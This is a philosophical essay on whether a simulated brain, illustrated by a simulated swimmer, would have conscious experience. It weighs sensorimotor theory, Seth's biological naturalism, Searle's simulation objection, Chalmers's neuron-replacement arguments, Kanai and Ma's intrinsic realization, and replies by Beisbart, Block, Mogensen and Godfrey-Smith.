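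Now suppose the program feeds the brain a recording of the sensory signals from somebody else's swim. The signals will stop matching the brain's commands when it sends one that the other swimmer did not. If the simulated swimmer tries to stop, for example, the signals from the arms will still be those of another stroke. By the account of felt movement in the cuff experiments, this feedback would not match the brain's prediction, so the swimmer might feel that something else was moving the arms, which would be more like being carried along than swimming.

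A recording would fit perfectly if the program ran a full swim, recorded every signal that reached the brain, reset the brain to its starting state and played the signals back. The simulated brain would go through the same states in both runs, because a digital program can repeat itself exactly, including any random numbers it used. Thompson and Cosmelli say that matching inputs would not keep two living brains in the same states, because brains are noisy and small differences grow. In the simulation, a different command would have changed the incoming signals during the original swim but not during the replay.

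On Block's view, the two runs should feel the same. O'Regan and Noë require the perceiver to be exploring an environment, and in the replay nothing responds to what the brain does, so their theory, taken strictly, implies that the replayed brain perceives nothing. But Clark reads Noë as treating know-how, rather than movement itself, as crucial, and the replayed brain has the same know-how as before. An embodied theorist who claims that the replay feels different has to explain how, since the swimmer would notice nothing during the replay that was absent during the swim.

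The simulated swimmer was first described as part of a closed loop, in which the body and the water respond to every command. If the simulation is accurate, the rules linking movement to sensation are the same as in a real pool. If it is slightly inaccurate, the water might feel strange for a while, as the world looks strange through new glasses.

Whether a simulated swimmer satisfies the sensorimotor theory depends on how one reads the theory. O'Regan and Noë distinguish the senses by the structure of the rules, not by the material of the nerves. They also say that a machine could have visual awareness if it mastered the rules and used them for thought and planning. On that reading, simulated water would serve as well as real water. Noë later sets stricter requirements. He says that experience takes place in "the active life of the skillful animal," and that perceiving as humans do requires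 a humanlike body. He could object that a simulated swimmer has no environment to explore.

The structural reading seems better supported, because the theory explains experience by the structure of the rules. It explains why water feels different from air by how each responds to movement. Simulated water responds in the same ways as real water, and requiring it to be wet adds nothing to that explanation. Thompson and Cosmelli insisted on real limbs because no computer could keep up with a living brain or store every possible movement in advance. Both difficulties are less serious for a simulated brain, because the program can pause the brain while it calculates the water, and it only has to calculate the strokes the swimmer actually makes. Thompson and Cosmelli might still object that the simulated body does not keep itself going, which is part of what they mean by a body.

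### Staying alive

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and he makes self-maintenance central to that argument. He uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

Seth starts with predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by guessing what is causing its sensory signals and correcting the guess when the signals do not fit. The brain also makes such guesses about the inside of the body, mainly to control it. When someone stands up, for example, blood pressure has to rise briefly to prevent fainting. Seth connects this kind of regulation with emotion, because emotions feel good or bad in ways that relate to survival. He suggests that a formless feeling of simply being alive may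 lie beneath all other experience.

Seth then argues that even single cells work to stay alive. A living cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and the boundary between it and its surroundings, a process known as autopoiesis. A computer does not make itself, and neither does a car factory, which only makes cars. In neurons, maintenance and signaling may be hard to separate. He cites a study in which some nerve impulses appeared to protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals.

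The link between cells and perception comes from the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how things continue to exist. To stay alive, an organism must remain in a narrow range of states, such as a body temperature near 37 degrees. It cannot directly measure its drift toward disorder, but it can limit a quantity called free energy, which depends on its sensory signals. Free energy is never lower than surprisal, a measure of how improbable those signals are under the organism's own model. Under certain assumptions, reducing free energy amounts to reducing prediction errors. Seth suggests that metabolism and perception may reduce free energy in physically the same sense, though he acknowledges that researchers dispute this and the principle's larger claims.

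If Seth is right, a more detailed simulated body would not give the simulated swimmer experiences. A program could include the swimmer's metabolism, and Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces an interview with Seth, notes that a complete brain simulation would have to include metabolism. But the simulated metabolism would not keep the chip in existence, and the chip could run perfectly while the simulated swimmer starved. Seth does not claim that consciousness requires carbon, and he allows that an artificial system might be conscious if it were in some relevant sense alive. He told Nautilus that simulating a brain on today's computers is not the same as building a conscious system, but added that he might be wrong.

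Other researchers have questioned both Seth's argument and his conclusion. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, welcomes the approach but says most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, also favors a biological view but thinks Seth's reliance on predictive processing is probably a mistake. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary that draws on research into very simple organisms and hybrids of living and engineered material, concludes that nobody is likely to find convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of. According to *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), biological naturalists often don't make clear which property computers lack or why it matters.

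Seth does name a property, self-maintenance, but why it matters is harder to explain. His evidence suggests that feelings help to regulate living bodies, and that signaling in real neurons is closely linked to keeping the cell alive. Neither point shows that something must maintain itself to have feelings. Someone could also accept that consciousness requires life but deny that this rules out the swimmer. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, contrasts Seth with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, who argue that life itself is computational. If they are right, a detailed enough simulated body might be alive.

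Seth's view differs most clearly from the sensorimotor theory if engineers connect the chip to a robot with arms, legs and pressure sensors and put the robot in a real pool, where it pushes against the water and its sensors register the resistance. Even someone who thinks the sensorimotor theory requires a physical body and world should then accept that the system has experiences, provided it has mastered the rules and uses them in thinking and planning. Seth would still doubt that the robot feels anything, because it does not rebuild its own parts or depend on its own activity to keep existing.

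## When is a simulation of something a real case of it?

Seth's remark that simulating a brain is not the same as building a conscious system repeats an older objection. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, observed that nobody expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighborhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave people drenched. He saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything, and he thought the same about pain and love. He also pointed out that a program can go through the formal steps by which a mammal produces milk without producing any milk.

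The best-known argument in Searle's paper is the Chinese room. Someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and produces the answers a native speaker might give, without understanding a word. The argument is about understanding, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, it does not directly support the conclusions about consciousness that Searle later drew. The comparison with simulated fires and storms more directly supports the claim that the simulated swimmer does not feel the water.

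### Adding, playing chess and copying a text

Some simulations produce the thing they simulate. A calculator app simulates a pocket calculator, and it really adds when someone enters 2 + 2. Two people who play chess on a screen are playing chess, even though they move no physical pieces. Similarly, a copy of a letter is as much a text as the original.

The letter is a less useful example than adding and playing chess. A text is a fixed arrangement of signs, so copying the arrangement copies the text. Adding and playing chess are processes. When a program displays the recorded moves of an old chess game, the arrangement is right, but nobody is playing, because neither side could move differently. If the experience of swimming is like any of these examples, it is like the processes.

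Searle considered the reply that minds differ from fires because brains and computers both process information and fires do not. He thought "information processing" was ambiguous. If it means what people do when they think about a sum, computers do not do it, because the symbols mean nothing to them. If it means only that an observer can describe a system as taking in and putting out information, then stomachs and rainstorms do it too. He accepted that his desk adding machine could calculate and denied only that it had mental states about its calculations.

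This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks processing information is obviously the same as thinking, but it doesn't explain why adding differs from burning. An adding machine calculates without understanding numbers, and so does a simulation of one, but a simulated fire burns nothing. Searle later argued that even computation depends on an observer, which might put the adding in doubt too, but most people would want a better reason to deny that calculators add.

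### Chalmers's test

*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) offers a test for separating simulations that are real cases of what they simulate from those that are not. Chalmers uses "causal topology" for the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or what physically connects them. Moving or stretching the system can preserve this pattern, as can replacing a small part with another that does the same job or swapping a mechanical link for an electrical one. A property is an "organizational invariant" if it survives every change that preserves the pattern.

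A well-designed simulation has the same pattern as its target, so it really has any of the target's properties that depend only on that pattern, which are called organizational invariants. It only simulates the rest.

Flying is not an invariant, because an airplane on the ground can keep the same pattern of interaction among its parts without flying. Digestion isn't one either. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same pattern, the system would eventually stop breaking down food and extracting energy from it. Hurricanes, which need wind and air, and swimming, which needs a liquid, aren't invariants either. Searle's fire and rainstorm fail the test for the same reason.

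A simulation of addition is real addition. If an engineer replaces a machine's brass gears with transistors, the machine still adds as long as the new parts affect one another in the right pattern. A simulated game of chess is also a real game, provided that the players can choose among the legal moves and each move changes the position as the rules require. The pieces can be wood, marble or dots on a screen.

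Chalmers claims that minds differ from digestion because implementing the right computation is enough to make something a mind. Digestion also implements a computation, as every physical process does. But the workstation on his desk could implement the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation is not what makes a process digestion.

He makes an exception for mental properties that depend partly on the surroundings. Someone who knows that it is raining where they are no longer knows this after moving somewhere dry, even if their brain has hardly changed. Similarly, a simulated swimmer who believed they were in a real lake would be mistaken, even if the water felt exactly as lake water feels to a person.

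Whether the feeling itself is an invariant is disputed. Chalmers thinks that states such as belief and learning are invariants because their causes and effects define them. He does not think causes and effects define experience, which he says is a matter of having "a particular feel" rather than performing a role. His case for treating experience as an invariant rests on a separate argument about replacing neurons with chips. Without such an argument, the test cannot classify the swimmer's experience, because whether a simulated mind can feel the water depends on whether the feeling requires anything besides the pattern.

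In *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) argues that a program can simulate the causal structure of a furnace without heating anything, because heating is a dynamical property, not a computational one. He thinks cognition is like heating in this respect. Part of his disagreement with Chalmers is about words, since Harnad counts the heat as part of the furnace's causal structure and Chalmers counts only which parts affect which. Their disagreement about minds could remain even if they agreed completely about furnaces.

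### Four relations between a model and its target

"Simulation" can mean several things. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) distinguishes four relations a machine might have to a brain.

External simulation depends on an observer who interprets one system's states as representing another's. For example, a meteorologist reads the numbers in a climate model as pressures and temperatures.

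A machine implements a computation if its physical states correspond to the computation's states and change as the computation requires for all relevant inputs, not just in one run. If one run were enough, almost any series of events could count as an implementation, because someone could label the events afterward to fit the computation.

Intrinsic realization also requires that the states belong to the machine itself. Each computational state must correspond to a real difference inside the machine, and disturbing one of these states must change what happens next as the computation specifies. This rules out cases where an observer sorts a machine's states into groups that follow the steps of a computation, but the groups make no difference to how the machine works.

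Duplication also reproduces the physical makeup of the original. A duplicate of a brain would be built like a brain, and a duplicate of a rainstorm would make people wet.

Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness is a matter of computation, it depends on intrinsic realization, which requires more than external simulation but less than duplication. On this view, the fact that a simulated brain is not a biological brain shows only that it is not a duplicate.

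### A system with two variables

Kanai and Ma explain intrinsic realization with a very small system. It has two variables, x and y, and an input, u, each of which is either 0 or 1. At every step the system replaces the old values of x and y with new ones, written x′ and y′:

x′ = y

y′ = x XOR u

XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. So x takes the old value of y, and y takes the old value of x, flipped if the input is 1. The system outputs x.

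Suppose it starts with x = 1 and y = 0 and receives the inputs 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The third column below shows what happens if nobody interferes, and the fourth shows what happens if an experimenter changes y from 1 to 0 at step 2.

| Step | Input u | x, y without interference | x, y after setting y to 0 at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
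| 3 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | none | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The interference first affects the output at step 3, when x takes the altered value of y and the output is 0 instead of 1. At step 4 the alteration is back in y, and at step 5 it reaches the output again. The alteration keeps going around the loop, so the output differs on every other step for as long as the system runs.

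Three machines each produce the same output as the undisturbed system. The first has two registers, which are small stores that each hold a number. One holds x, the other holds y, and a circuit updates them by the two rules. If an experimenter sets the y register to 0 at step 2, the machine goes through the values in the fourth column. This machine intrinsically realizes the system, whether its registers are made of silicon or some other stable material.

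The next machine is a lookup table, which lists the correct output for every possible sequence of inputs. Twenty steps already require more than a million entries, but an ideal table would pass any test that used only inputs and outputs. It has no part that works like y, so an experimenter could not set y to 0. Labelling certain entries "y = 0" would not help, because changing those entries would not send a change around a loop. If an engineer rebuilt the table to include a part that worked like y, Kanai and Ma would accept it, because it would no longer be just a table of outputs.

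The last machine plays a recording of the outputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, which is correct only for this starting state and these inputs. If the input at step 1 had been 0 instead of 1, the registers and the lookup table would both have given 0 at step 3, but the recording would still have given 1. The replayed swim discussed earlier differs because the program replayed only the signals from the body and kept simulating the brain.

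Kanai and Ma use a system with two variables to show what a simulated brain would have to be like, without suggesting that the system itself is conscious. For instance, disturbing a simulated neuron would have to change the simulation's later activity in the same way that disturbing the real neuron would change the brain's. Neither a film of a brain nor a file on a disk listing all the brain's connections meets this condition.

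### What follows if experience depends on organization

Kanai and Ma's main result is that if a system's conscious properties depend only on its intrinsic causal and computational organization, then any machine with the same organization as a brain has the same conscious properties. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The result makes "the same organization" more precise, but it gives no reason to believe that experience depends only on organization.

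No machine will match a brain exactly, so Kanai and Ma also consider approximate matches. Suppose we can measure how much two systems differ in organization and in experience, and the difference in experience is never more than L times the difference in organization, where L is a fixed number. Then if a brain and its simulation differ in organization by less than ε, they differ in experience by less than L × ε. A simulation with small rounding errors could therefore have almost the same experience as the brain it copied. But if a tiny physical change can make a large difference to what someone feels, the simulation has to include that physical detail too. Kanai and Ma leave open which is true.

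The theory has acknowledged gaps. Its mathematics so far covers only systems that change in separate steps, have a finite number of states and contain no randomness. It also has no rule for choosing the scale at which to describe a system's own states, although a machine may be organized differently at different scales.

They conclude that anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious must identify the organization it lacks and explain why that organization matters. This is a fair demand of someone who only repeats that simulated rain is dry. Seth tries to meet it by appealing to self-maintenance. Functionalists must still give their own reasons for thinking that nothing is missing.

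### Simulated water and a floating body

Kanai and Ma apply their distinctions to the water in the swimming pool. They argue that simulated water can play the causal roles of making a simulated body float or sink, dissolving salt or registering cooling, without making the computer wet.

In the simulated pool, the program calculates the upward push on the swimmer's body from the amount of water the body displaces. If a programmer increases the number for the water's density, the body floats higher, as people do in the Dead Sea. "Density" and "body" are the programmer's labels, but the effect is physical, because changing the number stored in one part of the computer's memory changes what is later stored in another. The engineer's dry hands are not evidence against this effect, which is only claimed to occur within the program.

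Someone may still prefer to say that nothing floats and that only a number has changed. For floating, this could be just a choice of words, since both sides agree about what happens in the chip. Whether the simulated swimmer feels cold is more than a choice of words. Simulated water can hold up simulated bodies without holding up real ones, but if the swimmer feels cold, then somebody feels cold, and the engineer outside would be wrong to deny it. So the water example answers people who expect a simulation's effects to show up outside the computer. It cannot show that the swimmer feels cold, because saying that the water feels cold to the swimmer already assumes that the swimmer is conscious.

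### Jupiter's gravity

The forum post that imagined a brain made of spark plugs also offers a version of Searle's argument. It describes a universe that contains only two Jupiter-sized spheres orbiting each other. An ordinary PC could calculate their motion as precisely as its memory allowed. It would calculate their gravity correctly but exert no more gravity than when switched off. To exert as much gravity as the spheres, it would have to contain two enormous spheres. The author argues that reasoning about a physical phenomenon is different from causing it, and that because experience is a physical phenomenon, a computer that correctly works out what a person feels does not necessarily feel it.

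The principle supports only the conclusion that a simulation of something is not necessarily a real case of it. That is much weaker than the author's claim that the machine must have a brain's form. The fact that experience is physical doesn't support the author's claim either, because a machine multiplying two numbers is also a physical event, and very different kinds of machines can do it.

Some replies to the post give counterexamples to the principle. One commenter observes that reasoning about reasoning does cause reasoning. Another suggests considering a really good poem instead of experience. If a program worked out every word a great poet would write, it would have produced the poem and not only facts about it.

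A third commenter imagines adding a moon to the simulated universe. The moon would have to move toward the spheres, and in that sense their gravity would be real for it. This reply has the same limit as the floating-body example.

The post's author asks the commenters why having the same computation should matter more than having the same number. Two apples are equal in number to the two halves of a brain, but replacing someone's brain with two apples would kill them. A functionalist can answer that the apples do nothing that the brain does, whereas a machine with the right computation would at least respond to signals as the brain does. That makes computation a better criterion than number, but it could still be the wrong one.

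Perhaps the most useful comment is from someone who accepts both kinds of example. Multiplying 1234 by 5678 gives the same answer in any material, but pulling on the moons of Jupiter requires mass. The commenter thinks people on each side mostly tell stories that make the brain seem more like multiplication or more like gravity.

### The whirlpool

In *Position*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) compare two ways of modeling a whirlpool. Water swirling in a basin is itself a whirlpool, with the wetness and momentum of one, so it is not really a model. A program that updates numbers labeled "velocity", "pressure" and "vorticity" (the local spin of the fluid) captures the structure of the motion but will never make the chip swirl. They call the water in the basin a physical replication and the program a computational simulation, and they accuse functionalists of confusing the two.

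Functionalists can accept the distinction without accepting the accusation. A brass replica of an old adding machine differs from an app that simulates the machine in the same way the basin differs from the program. Both the replica and the app add, even though only the replica has gears and weight.

Bekkers and Ciaunica therefore need a reason to think that a conscious subject is like a whirlpool and not like an adding machine. They find it in a theory they call Biological Idealism, which holds that experience is a fundamental part of reality. According to the theory, a living body that produces its own parts is what a conscious subject looks like from outside. They would count a perfect physical replica of a brain as a conscious subject if it were alive, but not a computer program. This settles the matter for anyone who accepts the theory, but they say no experiment could decide between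 idealism and physicalism, the view that reality is fundamentally physical. They think the choice has to rest on grounds such as coherence and simplicity.

Their own account of experience also makes the comparison with wetness less convincing. They say wetness is a matter of how large numbers of water molecules behave together, but they think experience is not a structure, a function or a kind of behavior. A simulated storm is dry because it has no water molecules. If experience is not the behavior of any kind of matter, the storm's dryness is poor evidence about whether a simulated swimmer can feel.

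### What an ordinary computer shares with a brain

So far, the functionalist side has assumed that a simulated brain would have the same pattern of causes as a real one. Chalmers says it would if the simulation were appropriately designed. Beisbart (2014), in *Are We Sims?*, doubts that simulations on general-purpose computers meet this condition.

He first considers how simulations represent things. A simulation contains equations about its target, but these often describe an imagined system that only resembles the target, such as a set of artificial particles unlike any in nature. Many simulations also produce pictures or films. None of this makes the computer similar to a brain. But scientists also use the programmed computer as a physical model, somewhat as car designers use a scale model, and in this case the computer might really resemble what it models.

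To find out how close a simulation of a brain is to a real case, Beisbart supposes that the computer running it prints a line of numbers for each moment of simulated time. The computer's state just before it prints a line corresponds to the brain state that the numbers describe. If the simulation is accurate, these computer states occur in the same order as the corresponding brain states. This is why scientists can learn about the brain by running the program.

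But the correspondence is between whole states, so we can infer little from it about the parts. An ordinary computer may store a simulated neuron's voltage in different places at different times. It computes each new value with a few simple operations on other stored numbers, following a stored program that has no counterpart in the brain. Beisbart concludes that the computer's parts do not interact the way neurons do. He thinks the similarity between whole states is too limited to make the computer conscious, even if consciousness depends on structure and not on material.

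In the two-variable system, a computer could move y to a new memory address after every step and record where it was. An experimenter could still look up the address, set y to 0 and get the values in the fourth column of the table. Beisbart would not count this y as a natural part of the machine. Kanai and Ma are more permissive, because they think a system's own units may be combinations of hardware elements. Neither side has a settled way to decide what counts as a part.

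Beisbart also argues that the hardware does the same sort of thing whether it is simulating a brain or a galaxy. If the hardware's natural physical properties determine whether it is conscious, it should be conscious in both cases or in neither. Otherwise, consciousness would depend on machine states that have nothing in common except what they represent, which he finds implausible.

The same reasoning would seem to show that a computer cannot play chess in the morning and do someone's taxes in the afternoon, which it can. Beisbart could answer that the rules of chess are a human convention, so people can count very different machine states as checkmate, but nobody can make a machine feel cold by convention. That is a good answer, and functionalists who use chess as an example need to explain why experience should be like it. Beisbart does not apply his argument to special hardware whose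 processors are connected as neurons are, and he allows that such hardware might be similar enough to a brain.

Beisbart's objection is stronger than the storm analogy because it identifies something an ordinary computer may lack. The storm analogy shows only that a simulation lacks properties that depend on the material of its target. It follows that the simulated swimmer feels nothing only if experience depends on material, as wetness does, and not on a pattern of causes, as addition does, and the two sides disagree about which it depends on.

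## Why think a simulated brain would have the same experiences?

We could test whether experience depends on material or on pattern by changing a brain's material while keeping its pattern. Nobody can do this yet, but Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that we can work out the most likely result in advance. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how cold the water feels to a swimmer. He concludes that two systems have the same qualia if they are in matching states and have the same organization, described in enough detail to determine everything they would do. For a brain, he expects a neuron-by-neuron description to be enough. The states have to match because a sleeping woman does not share the experiences of a twin who is awake and swimming.

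Chalmers accepts that people can coherently imagine a system with a person's organization and no experience, but he thinks the laws of nature probably rule out such a system. He argues for this by asking what else would have to be true if they allowed one.

### Replacing a swimmer's brain during a swim

Suppose a woman is swimming across a cold lake, and surgeons can operate on her brain without interrupting her. They replace one neuron with a silicon chip. The chip receives the electrical and chemical signals that used to reach the neuron, calculates how the neuron would have responded, and sends that response to the neighboring cells. The rest of her brain carries on as before, so her stroke does not change. When the surgeons replace the neuron beside it, the two chips can signal each other digitally and need chemical equipment only where they meet living cells. The surgeons continue until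 chips have replaced every neuron and any other brain cells that turn out to matter. Her limbs, skin and lungs are still flesh, and when she climbs out she says the water was freezing.

Suppose silicon cannot support experience. Then the woman felt the cold at the start of the swim and nothing at the end, so her experience must have either stopped suddenly or faded.

If her experience stopped suddenly, then replacing a single neuron with a chip would have ended all of it, and putting the neuron back would restore it. The surgeons could repeat the test on smaller and smaller parts of that neuron, until a few molecules made the difference between vivid experience and none. Chalmers considers this very unlikely, because no known basic law of nature has jumps of this kind. He points out that even when a small cause has a large effect, the effect passes through intermediate values, which here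 would mean that her experience faded.

If her experience faded, at some point the icy water would have felt lukewarm to her and she would hardly have felt its drag on her palms. But her brain was still organized the same way, so she would have said the water was icy. If people's beliefs depend on how their brains work, she would have believed it too. She would have been wrong about almost everything she was feeling while thinking as clearly as ever. Chalmers finds this implausible as well. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but they don't keep functioning as if they were awake. Some patients with brain damage insist that they can see although they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike the swimmer's.

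Chalmers concludes that her experience most likely did not fade at all. His argument resembles the old puzzle about taking grains from a heap of sand, which seems to show that a single grain is a heap. Unlike the puzzle, it does not assume that a small change can never matter. Chalmers allows for a smooth series of cases from full experience to none, but objects to what the middle cases would be like.

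### Could she be so wrong about what she feels?

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle described a patient who notices that he is going blind as silicon replaces his brain. He wants to cry out, but he hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. The swimmer might similarly feel her arms go numb, try to shout for help and hear herself remark on how cold the water is. Her beliefs about her experience would be true, but she could not express them.

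Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to her horror. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the operation, and Searle does not think the chips are doing the thinking. The reply is convincing unless a person can have a new thought without any change in how the brain is working. Searle also suggests that the replacement might leave the patient paralyzed. In that case the chips have failed to do the neurons' job, and the brain no longer has the same organization.

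Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports a better objection from Ned Block. If the swimmer is wrong about everything she feels, her ability to examine her own experience has broken down, so something is wrong with her. Chalmers calls her healthy because her brain is organized as it was before. That assumes that organization alone determines whether a mind is working properly, which someone who thinks it matters what a brain is made of will not accept. Mogensen agrees that the argument has a gap here, though he would not be surprised if someone closed it.

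Mogensen's own objection is that the swimmer's experience might neither fade nor suddenly stop. If someone replaced a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, there would at some stage be no definite answer to whether it was still a bronze statue, but it would never become a bronze of anybody else. Mogensen asks us to suppose that feeling cold water is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that only living tissue counts as brain. Halfway through the operation, there is then no definite answer to whether the swimmer has a brain, or to whether she feels the cold. But she definitely does not feel lukewarm water, so at no stage is she both definitely conscious and mistaken about her experience.

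This response requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. It also requires an experience to depend on the whole pattern. Otherwise, the surgeons could replace only the neurons that handle touch. She would then see the lake but not feel it, and would still insist that she felt it. Mogensen shows how someone who already thinks experience is a biological process can avoid Chalmers's conclusion. He does not claim to have shown that experience is a biological process.

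### Switching between neurons and silicon

Even if the silicon brain feels something, it might feel warmth where the woman felt cold. Chalmers uses a different operation to rule this out. His example is a person who sees red and a silicon copy who sees blue, but the argument also applies to temperature.

Imagine eleven versions of the swimmer, with chips replacing 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent of her brain. If the version with no chips feels cold and the all-chip version feels warm, then at least two neighboring versions must feel noticeably different, because nobody could get from cold to warm in ten unnoticeable steps. The surgeons build the silicon circuit that distinguishes those two versions and install it alongside the neural circuit that does the same job, with a switch that puts one or the other in control.

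Each time someone flips the switch, the water should suddenly feel warmer or colder to her. But both circuits send the same signals to the rest of her brain, so she does not flinch, lose her rhythm or notice anything, even if she is paying full attention to how the water feels. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than unnoticed fading. He adds that if such unnoticed changes were possible, they might be happening to everyone all the time, because the molecules in a brain change constantly without changing what its neurons do.

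He limits the circuit to about a tenth of the brain because, if the switch changed half of it, someone could say that a new person had replaced the swimmer and had no earlier feeling to compare. The argument leaves some possibilities open, which he considers arbitrary. A very slight difference in feeling could go unnoticed, as could a change in a sensation she was not attending to. A silicon brain that runs much faster or slower than hers could not share circuits with hers, although the surgeons could test a version that runs at the same speed.

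Performing the operation would not settle the matter. The swimmer would report that nothing had changed, and Chalmers thinks her report would be hard to dispute seriously. But his opponents expect the same report, since they think she would not notice the change.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, finds unnoticed switching less absurd. He thinks introspection could easily miss a real change in experience if the front of the brain receives the same signals as before. A commenter on his post correctly replies that Chalmers never claimed an unnoticed change was logically impossible, but Schwitzgebel's point also counts against Chalmers's milder claim that it is very unlikely. If people learn about their experiences through signals from elsewhere in the brain, identical signals would hide any difference. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now considers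 the fading argument the stronger of the two.

### From a hundred billion chips to one processor

By the end of the operation, the woman has a separate chip for each neuron. The simulated swimmer's brain instead consists of numbers in a computer's memory, and a single processor may update them all. To reach this case, Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people instead of chips. The people then take over one another's jobs and keep written records of each neuron's state, until one worker does everything. Chalmers thinks the system would still have experiences if its causal organization survived, even if only among "a system of marks on paper". The worker would not have these experiences, and neither would a computer's processor.

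Keeping the behavior the same does not guarantee that the organization survives, because the woman would swim and talk as before if an ideal lookup table replaced her brain. So each time two workers combine their jobs, the pattern of causes must stay the same as well as the behavior.

The system with two variables shows what changes when a single processor makes every update. It starts with x = 1, y = 0 and an input of 0, and its rules make the next values x = 0 and y = 1. Two registers with their own circuits can change at the same time, but a single processor has to write one value before the other. If it writes x first, it must keep a copy of the old x, because it needs that value to calculate y. For a moment the memory holds x = 0 and y = 0, a pair of values that never occurs in the undisturbed run. A processor that updates a hundred billion neurons one at a time goes through about a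 hundred billion partly updated states for every one that matches a state of the brain.

The step to one processor therefore needs the premise that stored records have the same organization as neurons, in the sense that matters for experience, if each record's next value depends on the other records as each neuron's next state depends on the other neurons. Under this premise, it doesn't matter that one processor produces all these dependencies in turn, or that it passes through states that match nothing in the brain.

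Beisbart would reject this premise because of his view of what counts as a part of a machine. The replacement argument cannot settle the question by itself, because Chalmers can say that the swimmer's thoughts are unchanged only if her brain's organization is unchanged, which Beisbart disputes. Still, someone who accepts that a hundred billion chips could feel the cold needs to explain why combining them would matter. If two neighboring chips were merged into one that stores two numbers, it would be strange for the water to feel less cold.

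### Block's population

Block has long argued that the right organization is not enough for experience. In *The China Brain* (1978), he first imagines a hollow head full of little men, with a card on the wall that shows the system's current state. Each man has a single task. For example, if the card reads G and a certain light comes on, one man presses a particular button and changes the card to M. Together, the men make the body behave as a person would.

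In the larger version, a billion people in China do these jobs for an hour. They communicate by two-way radio with each other and with an artificial body, and satellites display the letter that stands for the current state. If the body went swimming, the population would produce all its strokes and its complaints about the cold. But it seems absurd that the population as a whole would feel the water. Block does not think the system's slowness matters, because people might meet intelligent beings who seemed almost motionless until they were seen in sped-up film.

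Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising for a mass of neurons to have experiences. Block had already considered this reply. He grants that brains seem unlikely to have experiences too, but says we know that we have both brains and experiences, and we have no such knowledge about populations. The body's screams would not be good evidence of pain either, because its designers built the system to imitate a person. For the same reason, what the simulated swimmer says about the cold would not be good evidence that it feels cold.

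These are good reasons not to assume that the population is conscious. But Block also says that people should reject a theory with an absurd consequence only if they have no independent reason to believe the consequence. The replacement argument is meant to provide such a reason. Surgeons could replace the woman's neurons one at a time with people carrying radios, and the same questions about fading would arise.

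Each person in Chalmers's population does the job of one neuron, but nothing in Block's population corresponds to a particular neuron, because each person is responsible for one rule and a single letter in the sky gives the state of the whole system. Someone could therefore agree with Block that his population feels nothing and still think that a population organized like a brain would feel the water.

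Pautz and Stoljar write in *Introduction*, their survey of Block's philosophy, that he later thought the population could be intelligent and have beliefs and desires but should not be credited with experience. It might then believe that it felt cold when it felt nothing. Chalmers admits that such a mistake is less strange when whoever makes it has no experience at all. His argument is a stronger challenge to Block in a mixed case, where half the swimmer's neurons remain and she still feels something.

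### No replacement part does exactly the same job

These arguments all suppose that a replacement part can do exactly what a neuron does. Godfrey-Smith doubts this in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*. Neurons process information while keeping themselves alive, and the two activities are hard to separate. Small molecules such as nitric oxide spread through the brain and alter the connections between neurons. Blood vessels and supporting cells also release and absorb these molecules. A neuron changes slightly whenever it is active, so it never responds to the same signal in quite the same way twice, whereas engineers design computer chips to avoid such changes.

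A neuron also takes part in the brain's large-scale rhythms. Godfrey-Smith thinks that these rhythms help determine when each neuron fires, and that a slight change in timing may change which group of cells the neuron works with. A chip that only passed signals to its neighbors would not contribute to the rhythms as the neuron did.

So the swimmer's behavior would change as the chips replaced her neurons. She might begin a stroke a millisecond late or lift her hand a millimeter higher. Godfrey-Smith does not think these differences would themselves alter her experience, but they would be signs of many differences inside her brain, some of which might. We therefore need not conclude that her experience would stay the same.

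Chalmers replies that his principle applies only to systems that actually have the same organization, so it would still be true if silicon could not do a neuron's job. But defended this way, the principle implies nothing about the simulated swimmer.

His more useful reply, which Godfrey-Smith describes, is that random noise affects neurons, so even the original brain could have responded in slightly different ways. A chip that stays within that range does as well as the brain can reliably do. Godfrey-Smith answers that the differences build up over time, because each response changes how the neuron will respond later. They probably would, but that does not mean experience would fade. If the woman had slept badly the night before, millions of her neurons would have behaved differently during the swim, and she would still have felt the cold. Godfrey-Smith needs to show that the differences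 a chip makes are of a more serious kind. He acknowledges that his criticism of the replacement argument does not show this, and that a present-day computer might still reproduce everything that matters much. His positive case rests on the brain rhythms.

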